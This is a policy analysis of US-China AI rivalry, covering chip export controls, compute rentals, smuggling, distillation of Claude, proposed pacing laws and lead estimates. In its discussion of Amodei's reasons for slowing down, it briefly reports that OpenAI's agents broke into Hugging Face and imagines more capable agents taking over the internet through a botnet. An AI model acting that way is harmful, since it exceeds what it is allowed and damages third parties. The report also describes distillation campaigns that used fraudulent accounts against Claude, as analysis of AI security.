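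The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Exporters can apply for a licence, but BIS can refuse. BIS later said it aimed to stop China from buying or making the advanced chips that matter most for military advantage.

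Since then companies have repeatedly found gaps in the controls, and BIS has closed them a year or more later. The 2022 rule judged chips partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS switched to "performance density", roughly the computing power per square millimetre of chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries, to catch chips sent to China through other countries.

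In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added some of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to its export controls, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains. The same package, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), widened Washington's control over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which can include memory chips from South Korea.

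The Trump administration then loosened the policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. In May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and BIS began considering applications in January 2026. Exporters must show that the sales don't harm American buyers, and their Chinese customers must provide the chips for independent testing in the United States, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. The United States also collects a 25% tariff on the chips. It still forbids sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions'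 worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell chip could still pay a data centre in Malaysia to run one for it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this large gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will use its chips to give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts this to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster by the standards of frontier AI.

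The rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks buyers are especially likely to pass them on. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design advanced chips and have foreign factories make them.

The legal basis for restricting rentals of computing power is shaky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that selling computing power was a service outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to expand its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules prohibited these rentals all along, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) finds hard to take seriously. The government was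 also divided. In an unusual statement about its own regulation, BIS said in its press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

### Where China gets its computing power

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their AI compute abroad and get another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times. Most of the rest comes from Chinese chips and legally imported chips. ServerNews reports that the institute puts the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, rising to 8.8 million in 2027.

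All of these figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total compute, but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, because they tend to be in bigger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's whole supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

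Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch calls this roughly a third of China's compute. IFP's estimate of a fifth is consistent with this if smuggling continued, because China's total has grown a lot since 2025, and a fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000.

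C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, found three smuggling routes: Chinese universities buy Nvidia chips as part of large mixed contracts, traders send them through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and shell companies hide the real buyer. Shell companies were the largest route. The university purchases C4ADS tracked between July 2025 and January 2026 came to only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million. ChinaTalk reports a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company said to have bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has since begun tracking where its chips are.

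Renting should be easier to stop than smuggling. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese customers is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and data centres that large are hard to hide. But the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a business with a big short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks that business is ByteDance. If ByteDance can say that it uses the chips only to recommend videos, and nobody checks, the rule won't stop much of the renting it is meant to stop. It also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

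ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. A week after the rule came out, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips.

Early signs suggest it is having an effect anyway. Oracle had already cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Small Chinese labs are in the most trouble because they make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

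ChinaTalk estimates that the rule sets China's supply of compute back by about six months, but the American lead would grow by less than that. If the rule ended every rental and Chinese companies found no replacement, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 8.8 million, based on IFP's forecast. At the rough conversion used earlier, 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute, that loss would add a little under two months to the American lead. That would still be useful, but it depends on perfect enforcement.

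### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, SMIC makes them, and CXMT is trying to supply the memory. All three are struggling. SMIC can't produce the most advanced chips, and its capacity is growing slowly because it has trouble getting good equipment. CXMT has started making HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable.

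In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

Some evidence suggests that chip controls may not preserve the American lead. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend processors if it used all its capacity for them. Each die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, needs fast memory beside it, so CXMT's memory production may limit China's output more than SMIC's capacity does. Huawei says its next training chip will arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

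The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. A rising domestic share doesn't show that China has more compute, though people who think the controls are failing often cite figures like this. If China stopped importing chips, the domestic share would rise to 100% even though China would be getting less compute. The forecast does suggest that by 2028 Washington will have much less left to withhold.

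### Copying, and the defences against it

Chinese companies can also make up for scarce chips by training on the answers of American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven companies. The table combines the February breakdown in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) with the later one in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

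| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

The September report also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check how it linked each account to a company. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company learned, since a million carefully chosen questions could teach a model more than 100 million random ones.

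Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Alibaba then used the reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models. It also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. That isn't distillation, and a company benefits from such help even if it never trains on Claude's output.

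The American government agrees with Anthropic. In September 2026 NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The three agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. But the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies should have caught this discrepancy, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

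ServerNews reports that Beijing has rejected the charge of aggressive and malicious distillation, and Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. The labs could be right even if Anthropic's claims about the accounts are true. Distillation breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but it is unclear whether it is also illegal. Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that such campaigns are illegal, which would be unnecessary if the law plainly said so.

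American companies now look for suspicious patterns of questions, share information about accounts and hide their models' reasoning. The three agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers slightly worse answers, which would annoy honest customers suspected by mistake.

The evidence that these defences work is mixed. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract the hacking abilities of its Fable model, found the defences too strong and went back to an older model. Yet the agencies' advisory says Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Both can be true if Anthropic protects hacking abilities more closely than ordinary programming abilities. DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty now that American models hide their reasoning, and Tom's Hardware suggests the defences could help widen the American lead to nine months. IFP's estimate of how much China gains from distillation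 also suggests that the defences could widen the lead, though it is just as uncertain.

### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Anthropic made its case for denial in May 2026 with *2028*, which describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in the chip controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, it doesn't, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI spreads around the world.

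Anthropic argues that compute matters more than anything else, and that an advantage in it will compound as AI does more of the research. It also thinks a big lead would be good for safety, because companies with a rival close behind feel pressure to release models early and governments become reluctant to regulate. The lead would also, in its view, give America more influence in safety talks with China.

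A 24-month lead looks optimistic. Anthropic cites a study which found that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. On the same rough conversion, that gives a lead of about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require more than 160 times as much compute. Anthropic could reply that this conversion comes from a period when people did most of the research, and that it will change as AI systems do more of it. That may be true, but the forecast then depends on recursive self-improvement as well as export controls.

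Having only two scenarios also makes the choice look easier than it is. Neither describes a future in which Washington tightens all its restrictions and China still builds enough of its own chips, or one in which America gains a long lead but its companies keep racing each other.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese companies that charge far less, and it wants Washington to promote American AI abroad to deny Chinese AI the "global footholds" it needs. But it also refuses to serve companies in China, which must cost it money, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that it has consistently supported export restrictions. Its apparent sincerity is a reason to take its argument seriously, but not to accept its estimate of the benefits.

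### The case against denial

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, is one of the best-known critics of the controls. He and others argue that the controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance, invite retaliation and spoil the chances of cooperation on AI safety. Consultants like Triolo advise multinational companies that often want to keep trading with China, so he has a stake in the debate too.

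The point about self-reliance is partly right. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled in two years to about a fifth, and Tencent plans to spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027. Chinese engineers who have to make Huawei's software work also improve it for later customers. But Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before October 2022, as Anthropic points out, and that investment hasn't given China enough good chips.

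Selling China more chips wouldn't obviously help either. Beijing has in effect blocked most imports of the H200, with exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, so it evidently wants self-reliance whether or not America sells. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei can't meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. Beijing may have turned the chips down because earlier controls taught it not to depend on American suppliers, but relaxing the controls now probably wouldn't change its mind.

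Retaliation is a stronger objection, because it has already worked. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. China then tightened its own controls on rare earth minerals, which American factories need. In November, after trade talks, Washington suspended the September rule for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Controls may still be useful, but their strength depends on how much economic harm Washington will accept.

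The claim about cooperation has weaker support so far. Beijing objected to the November rule but didn't leave talks on AI safety. It might be less cooperative on a treaty that would impose real limits on it.

### Does denial buy time for restraint?

A longer lead would let the United States slow down for longer without falling behind, and Amodei supports the controls partly for this reason. But the controls don't make anyone slow down, and American companies could use the extra months to build faster. People in Washington told Qian that tighter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will instead become a permanent argument against pacing. Avoiding this would require deciding in advance how long a lead is enough and what to do with it, which neither Anthropic's paper nor the November rule does.

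American intelligence agencies report that Chinese leaders already believe Washington wants to contain them, so one more rule about data centres in Malaysia would add little to their suspicions. The goal of "locking in" a lead, as Anthropic puts it, would do more damage. If Chinese officials expect to stay behind forever however well they behave, they have no reason to accept limits in the meantime.

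So these restrictions probably make it somewhat easier for America to slow down alone, but harder for the two countries to agree on limits unless Washington says what China must do to have them eased. So far Washington has eased controls in return for money and minerals. It let Nvidia sell the H200 in exchange for a 25% cut of the sales, and it suspended the ownership rule as part of a trade truce. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it will get chips by threatening American factories rather than by making its AI safer. Washington could instead tie some of the controls to Chinese limits on frontier AI, but if UBS is roughly right about 2028, that offer would be worth much to Beijing for only about two years.

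## Could the United States slow down alone and keep its lead?

The United States could probably slow its AI development by a few months, without any promise from China, and still have the better models. A slowdown of a year or two would be much riskier. The risk depends largely on how much Chinese companies would also slow down if they had less American work to learn from, and nobody has measured that well.

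### Why Amodei wants a slower pace

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. And in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

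Amodei thinks the slowdown people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more testing, research into what happens inside models, and running the companies' operations more carefully.

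His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with desks, badges and laptops, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether the company was keeping its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

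According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. If the lead is seven months and Chinese companies keep going at full speed, a one-year slowdown would put the United States five months behind.

Amodei wants more time than the lead allows, so he proposes lengthening it. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks chip controls and better protection against theft could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But he fears the botnet could come within a year, so much of the extra lead would arrive too late for the danger that worries him most.

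### A waiting period

On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei turned his plan into principles for legislation. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants a law with five elements, two of which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, describes in some detail:

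- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
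- Companies would pace the frontier more generally.

Under the speed limit, a company that finished a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, Freedom Bunker reports. People would use the time to study the model. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

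A company that takes six months to build each generation of AI would take nine if all work stopped during a 90-day wait, so it would move at two-thirds of its old speed. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. But if AI did all the research and built each generation in a month, the same wait would stretch one month to four, and the company would move at a quarter of its old speed. The rule would therefore slow a company fairly little today but a great deal in a rapid takeoff, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

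Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own, and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones, except for safety work. It presumably chose 14 days rather than 90 because a company that waited three months alone would fall behind competitors that didn't.

Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No particular incident caused the delay, and Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The company is also holding back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, although in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*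 the blogger thezvi complains that AI companies aren't giving evaluators as much access as employees.

None of this shortens the United States' lead much, because the lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If every American company had waited six weeks, the country would have lost about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

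### OpenAI's proposal

On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI becomes, while Amodei mainly wants to limit how fast it improves.

They propose two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a company should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

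To set the thresholds, OpenAI would use *perplexity* alongside other tests, and it has published its own scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has N pieces and the model gave each piece, before seeing it, a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Anyone can calculate perplexity for an open-weight model, including most of the big Chinese ones, without Beijing's help. But scores are comparable only on the same text, and a company could improve its score by training on that text. A model can also get much better at hacking through practice without getting better at predicting ordinary writing.

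Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

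They don't mention China either, though they say that AI developers must keep competing nationally as well as commercially. This is a serious gap because a limit on capability is harder to keep alone than a limit on speed. A leader that slows down can stay ahead if its rival is slower still, but one that stops at a fixed level will eventually lose its whole lead to any rival that keeps advancing. OpenAI seems to understand the problem as it applies to other AI companies. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were following similar standards, and it wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

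### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frighten them. In a post of 13 September, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without a new regulator or an exemption from antitrust law. He added that they have commercial reasons to do so, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a bad cyberattack could bring enormous lawsuits. Sacks wrote that if they insist on regulation first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

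He had made this accusation before, in October 2025, when he said Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he called a plan to test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win if the plan went ahead.

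These positions are hard to reconcile. In August he said a queue for testing would let China win the race, but in September he was happy for the two leading companies to slow down as much as they liked. He could answer that companies can end a voluntary slowdown the moment China gets close, while a law takes years to repeal. That flexibility is a real advantage, but it also means that nobody can count on the slowdown lasting.

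The accusation of capture has some basis. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would crush companies too small to afford them. It also describes financial and family ties between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Amodei recommends. METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator paid that much by a company has a reason to go easy on it.

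The worry about small companies is weaker, because a rule for frontier models affects only the companies that train them, though it could still keep out a company about to become the next Anthropic. But these are all reasons to keep Anthropic from designing the law or choosing its own inspectors, and someone could accept them and still want a law. Karpf, who also doesn't want Amodei setting the pace, thinks a few unregulated companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

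Amodei's second essay in effect answers Sacks. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says that regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, that obeying the new law should not protect them from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to go further. A company that only wanted protection from competition and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite. He also says nobody should rely on big technology companies' self-regulation alone. Anthropic then slowed down without a law, roughly as Sacks had demanded, while Google kept releasing models. Google says its latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, so the frontier isn't much of a duopoly.

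### Why a follower slows down too

If America slowed down and Chinese companies kept up their pace, they would eventually take the lead. ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that they probably couldn't keep up that pace, because a slower America would give them less to copy, buy or learn from.

If American companies developed AI at half speed for a year, they would give up six months of progress at today's pace. A seven-month lead would shrink to one month if China's progress didn't depend on America's at all. If half of China's progress depended on America's, China would lose three months too, and the lead would shrink to four months. If all of it did, the lead wouldn't shrink. The true share is probably in between, but nobody has established what it is.

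ChinaTalk examines two ways of slowing down. One is to restrict what companies put into AI development, for example by capping their compute or limiting how much they use AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a laboratory that gives up a big share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

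The other way is to keep building at full speed but release models later, after more safety testing. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. The American company's real lead is nine months. If it holds the model until September instead, and the Chinese company can't make progress without studying the release, the Chinese company will catch up the following April, and the real lead will grow to 15 months. If the Chinese company doesn't need the release, it will still catch up in October, and the real lead will stay at nine months. ChinaTalk therefore expects later release to preserve the real lead and perhaps widen it.

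If the Chinese company caught up in October, however, customers would have the American model for only a month before a Chinese equivalent was available. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose money but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. The example also doesn't account for American companies having less to spend on chips if they lost enough revenue.

ChinaTalk doesn't count delaying a model's release as pacing, because AI keeps getting more capable inside the laboratory. A delay makes it harder for criminals to use the model and for others to copy it. It does much less to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

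### What a cut in compute would cost

The Institute for Progress's figures give a rough idea of what the United States would lose by restricting compute. Neither the institute nor ChinaTalk does the following calculation, so its results are only illustrative.

The institute's figure of a 16-fold American compute advantage translates to a lead of about 13 months, or 3.25 months for each doubling. If Washington halved the compute that American laboratories use for research, the advantage would fall to eightfold, or 9.75 months. Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months by copying, which would leave a lead of 3.25 months. If Washington cut research compute to a quarter of its current level, the advantage would fall to fourfold, or 6.5 months, and copying would eliminate the lead.

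The table repeats this with Avi Parrack's estimate of a ninefold advantage. All leads are in months.

| American research compute | Ratio to China's | Lead without copying | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Quarter | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Full | 9 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Half | 4.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
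| Quarter | 2.25 | 3.8 | None | 1.9 |

Copying should yield less when there is less to copy, so the last column assumes that Chinese companies always recover half of the lead, as they do in the institute's estimate. On that assumption, America would keep some lead even after giving up three-quarters of its research compute. If copying is instead always worth 6.5 months, halving research compute nearly wipes out the lead on the ninefold ratio. In the bottom row, subtracting 6.5 months would put China almost three months ahead, which can't be right because copying a leader can't put anyone ahead of it.

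The calculation also assumes that each doubling stays worth 3.25 months. If that holds, a cut in compute would shorten the American lead only once. If American laboratories' compute then grew as fast as China's, the lead would stay at its new length.

The results are less reassuring if the right comparison is between one leading American laboratory and one Chinese rival. Parrack puts the American laboratory's advantage at about 3.5 to one, which amounts to a lead of about six months. Halving that ratio would reduce the lead to 2.6 months even if Chinese companies copied nothing, and quartering it would put the American laboratory slightly behind.

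### Chips as the lasting advantage

Parrack, writing for Forethought, isn't very worried about this, because he thinks a few months of research is the wrong thing to protect. He calls America's lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can copy models or steal weights and research secrets. AI companies aren't on course to protect themselves from a foreign government's spies, and he thinks a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. America's advantage in chips should last for years.

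His central argument is that America could match China's AI research and still have far more compute left for running AI. Suppose America has nine units of compute and China has one, and China uses half of its unit for research. An American laboratory could match that with half a unit, leaving America 8.5 units for running AI, 17 times China's remaining half unit. That ratio is somewhat too high, because several American laboratories would want to keep up. If four of them each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14. Either way, America could run many more AI workers in its economy and put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker.

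This argument holds only if the two countries' models are about equally good. If Chinese models could find flaws that American ones couldn't, more American defenders might not help much. The chips would also be in use for other work when a crisis began, and somebody would have to take them from paying customers.

Parrack also thinks that a laboratory could slow down without losing any of its research lead. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which means that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On that estimate, an American laboratory with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's research compute could give up about 70% of that compute and still match the rival's speed. If it used twice as much as the rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and extend its lead, while freeing more than 40% of its research compute for safety and security.

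The American lead has moved up and down since 2023, although it should have grown quickly if American laboratories already work almost twice as fast as Chinese ones. Chinese laboratories probably make up much of the difference because they can copy and because catching up is easier than going first. An American laboratory working 1.4 times as fast as its rival might therefore still lose ground.

His point about accidents is stronger. OpenAI's failures this year led it to pause training and cancel a release, delaying it by weeks or months. If working at a steadier pace prevented such mistakes, a company might progress nearly as fast as it would by rushing.

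### If AI starts improving itself

Amodei's speed limit is meant for recursive self-improvement. That is also where slowing down alone would be riskiest for the United States, because a leader gives up more by waiting when progress is faster.

Suppose an American laboratory reaches the point where AI can build its successor in a month, but a 90-day rule makes it wait three months between generations. It finishes new generations in months 1, 5, 9 and 13. A Chinese laboratory reaches the same point seven months later and doesn't wait, so it finishes its generations in months 8, 9, 10 and 11. It takes the lead in month 11, four months after it started. If a shortage of chips makes each Chinese generation take two months, the Chinese laboratory doesn't take the lead until month 19.

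In this example, the United States can follow the rule alone and keep its lead for a while, but not for long after China's AI starts improving itself. A law could let the government shorten the wait if it found that a Chinese laboratory had reached that stage, but the government would have to find out in time. Amodei hopes that the two countries will eventually agree on a speed limit, which would remove the problem.

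Delaying the release of the best coding models might do more to protect the American lead than delaying any other release. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself, and are closest to American companies there. Coding also matters to the lead because most AI research is software work. Hiding a model's reasoning gives limited protection against copying, because a customer can still see which files the model edited and which tests it ran, and can train another model on those actions.

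### If Chinese companies innovate on their own

The case for slowing down alone is weaker if Chinese companies make most of their progress themselves. Kumari cites reporting by Fortune that Chinese laboratories have reduced the computation their models need, and that some of their models can do about 75% of the engineering tasks on one platform at a fifth of the American cost. American models are still better at the hardest tasks, according to the same report. These results show that Chinese companies can build capable models with fewer resources, but leave open whether they could have reached the frontier without other companies ahead of them.

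ChinaTalk replies that laboratories with more chips should still make more discoveries, and that Chinese innovations reach American companies too. Both points are reasonable, but they concern who innovates more. America could have most of the new ideas and still lose its lead if it stopped using them for a year.

This winter might provide some evidence. Anthropic has delayed a model and OpenAI has cancelled one, so Chinese companies may have less to learn from. If their progress slows, that would support ChinaTalk's argument. But Washington restricted their access to rented chips in November, which could also slow them, and Google is still releasing models they can study. The evidence would be much clearer if all the American companies slowed down together while China's access to chips stayed the same.

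### How large a lead is enough?

The people Zilan Qian asked in Washington couldn't answer this question, and the people writing about pacing don't have a number either. In thezvi's summary, Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Parrack would accept rough equality in research as long as America kept its chips. thezvi thinks America could slow down by more than Amodei allows, and doubts that China would push the frontier very far if it caught up. Anthropic says America's main task is not to squander its advantage, but doesn't say how much of that advantage America could safely use for safety work.

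Part of the difficulty is measuring the lead. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still likes the idea of pacing it better than a pause. Bauschard cares more about specific advantages than a general lead, and would ask whether an advantage helps with attack or defence, whether it works outside a benchmark, and how long it would last. The United States might need a large lead in finding software flaws but almost none in writing advertisements.

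The United States could decide how much of a lead to keep by estimating how long it would need to recover if it slowed down too much. It would have to notice that China was speeding up, decide to respond, and get its own research back to full speed. If noticing and deciding took two months and speeding up took three, it would need to keep a lead of at least five months, and could use any time beyond that for safety. These figures are invented, but the government could estimate the real ones. In this example, a nine-month lead would leave four months for safety, while a four-month lead would already be a month too short. Published estimates of the current lead include both nine and four months.

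## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on?

The two governments have agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their leaders have also agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons and, according to the Americans, must be involved in major military operations. They have not agreed to any limits on developing AI, including superintelligence.

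### The first promises, 2024 to May 2026

Officials from the two countries held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not commit to anything, including another meeting.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest promise the two countries have made about AI, because it names a specific decision, but it covers only that decision. Either military could still let AI watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little else to rely on. The agreement also included no way to check that the promise is kept. It was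 probably easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine fire its nuclear weapons.

Little followed until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said there would be a "protocol", meant particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The two governments gave few details of what they would discuss.

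### The September agreement

The talks began a few days before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who run those negotiations, also led the AI dialogue.

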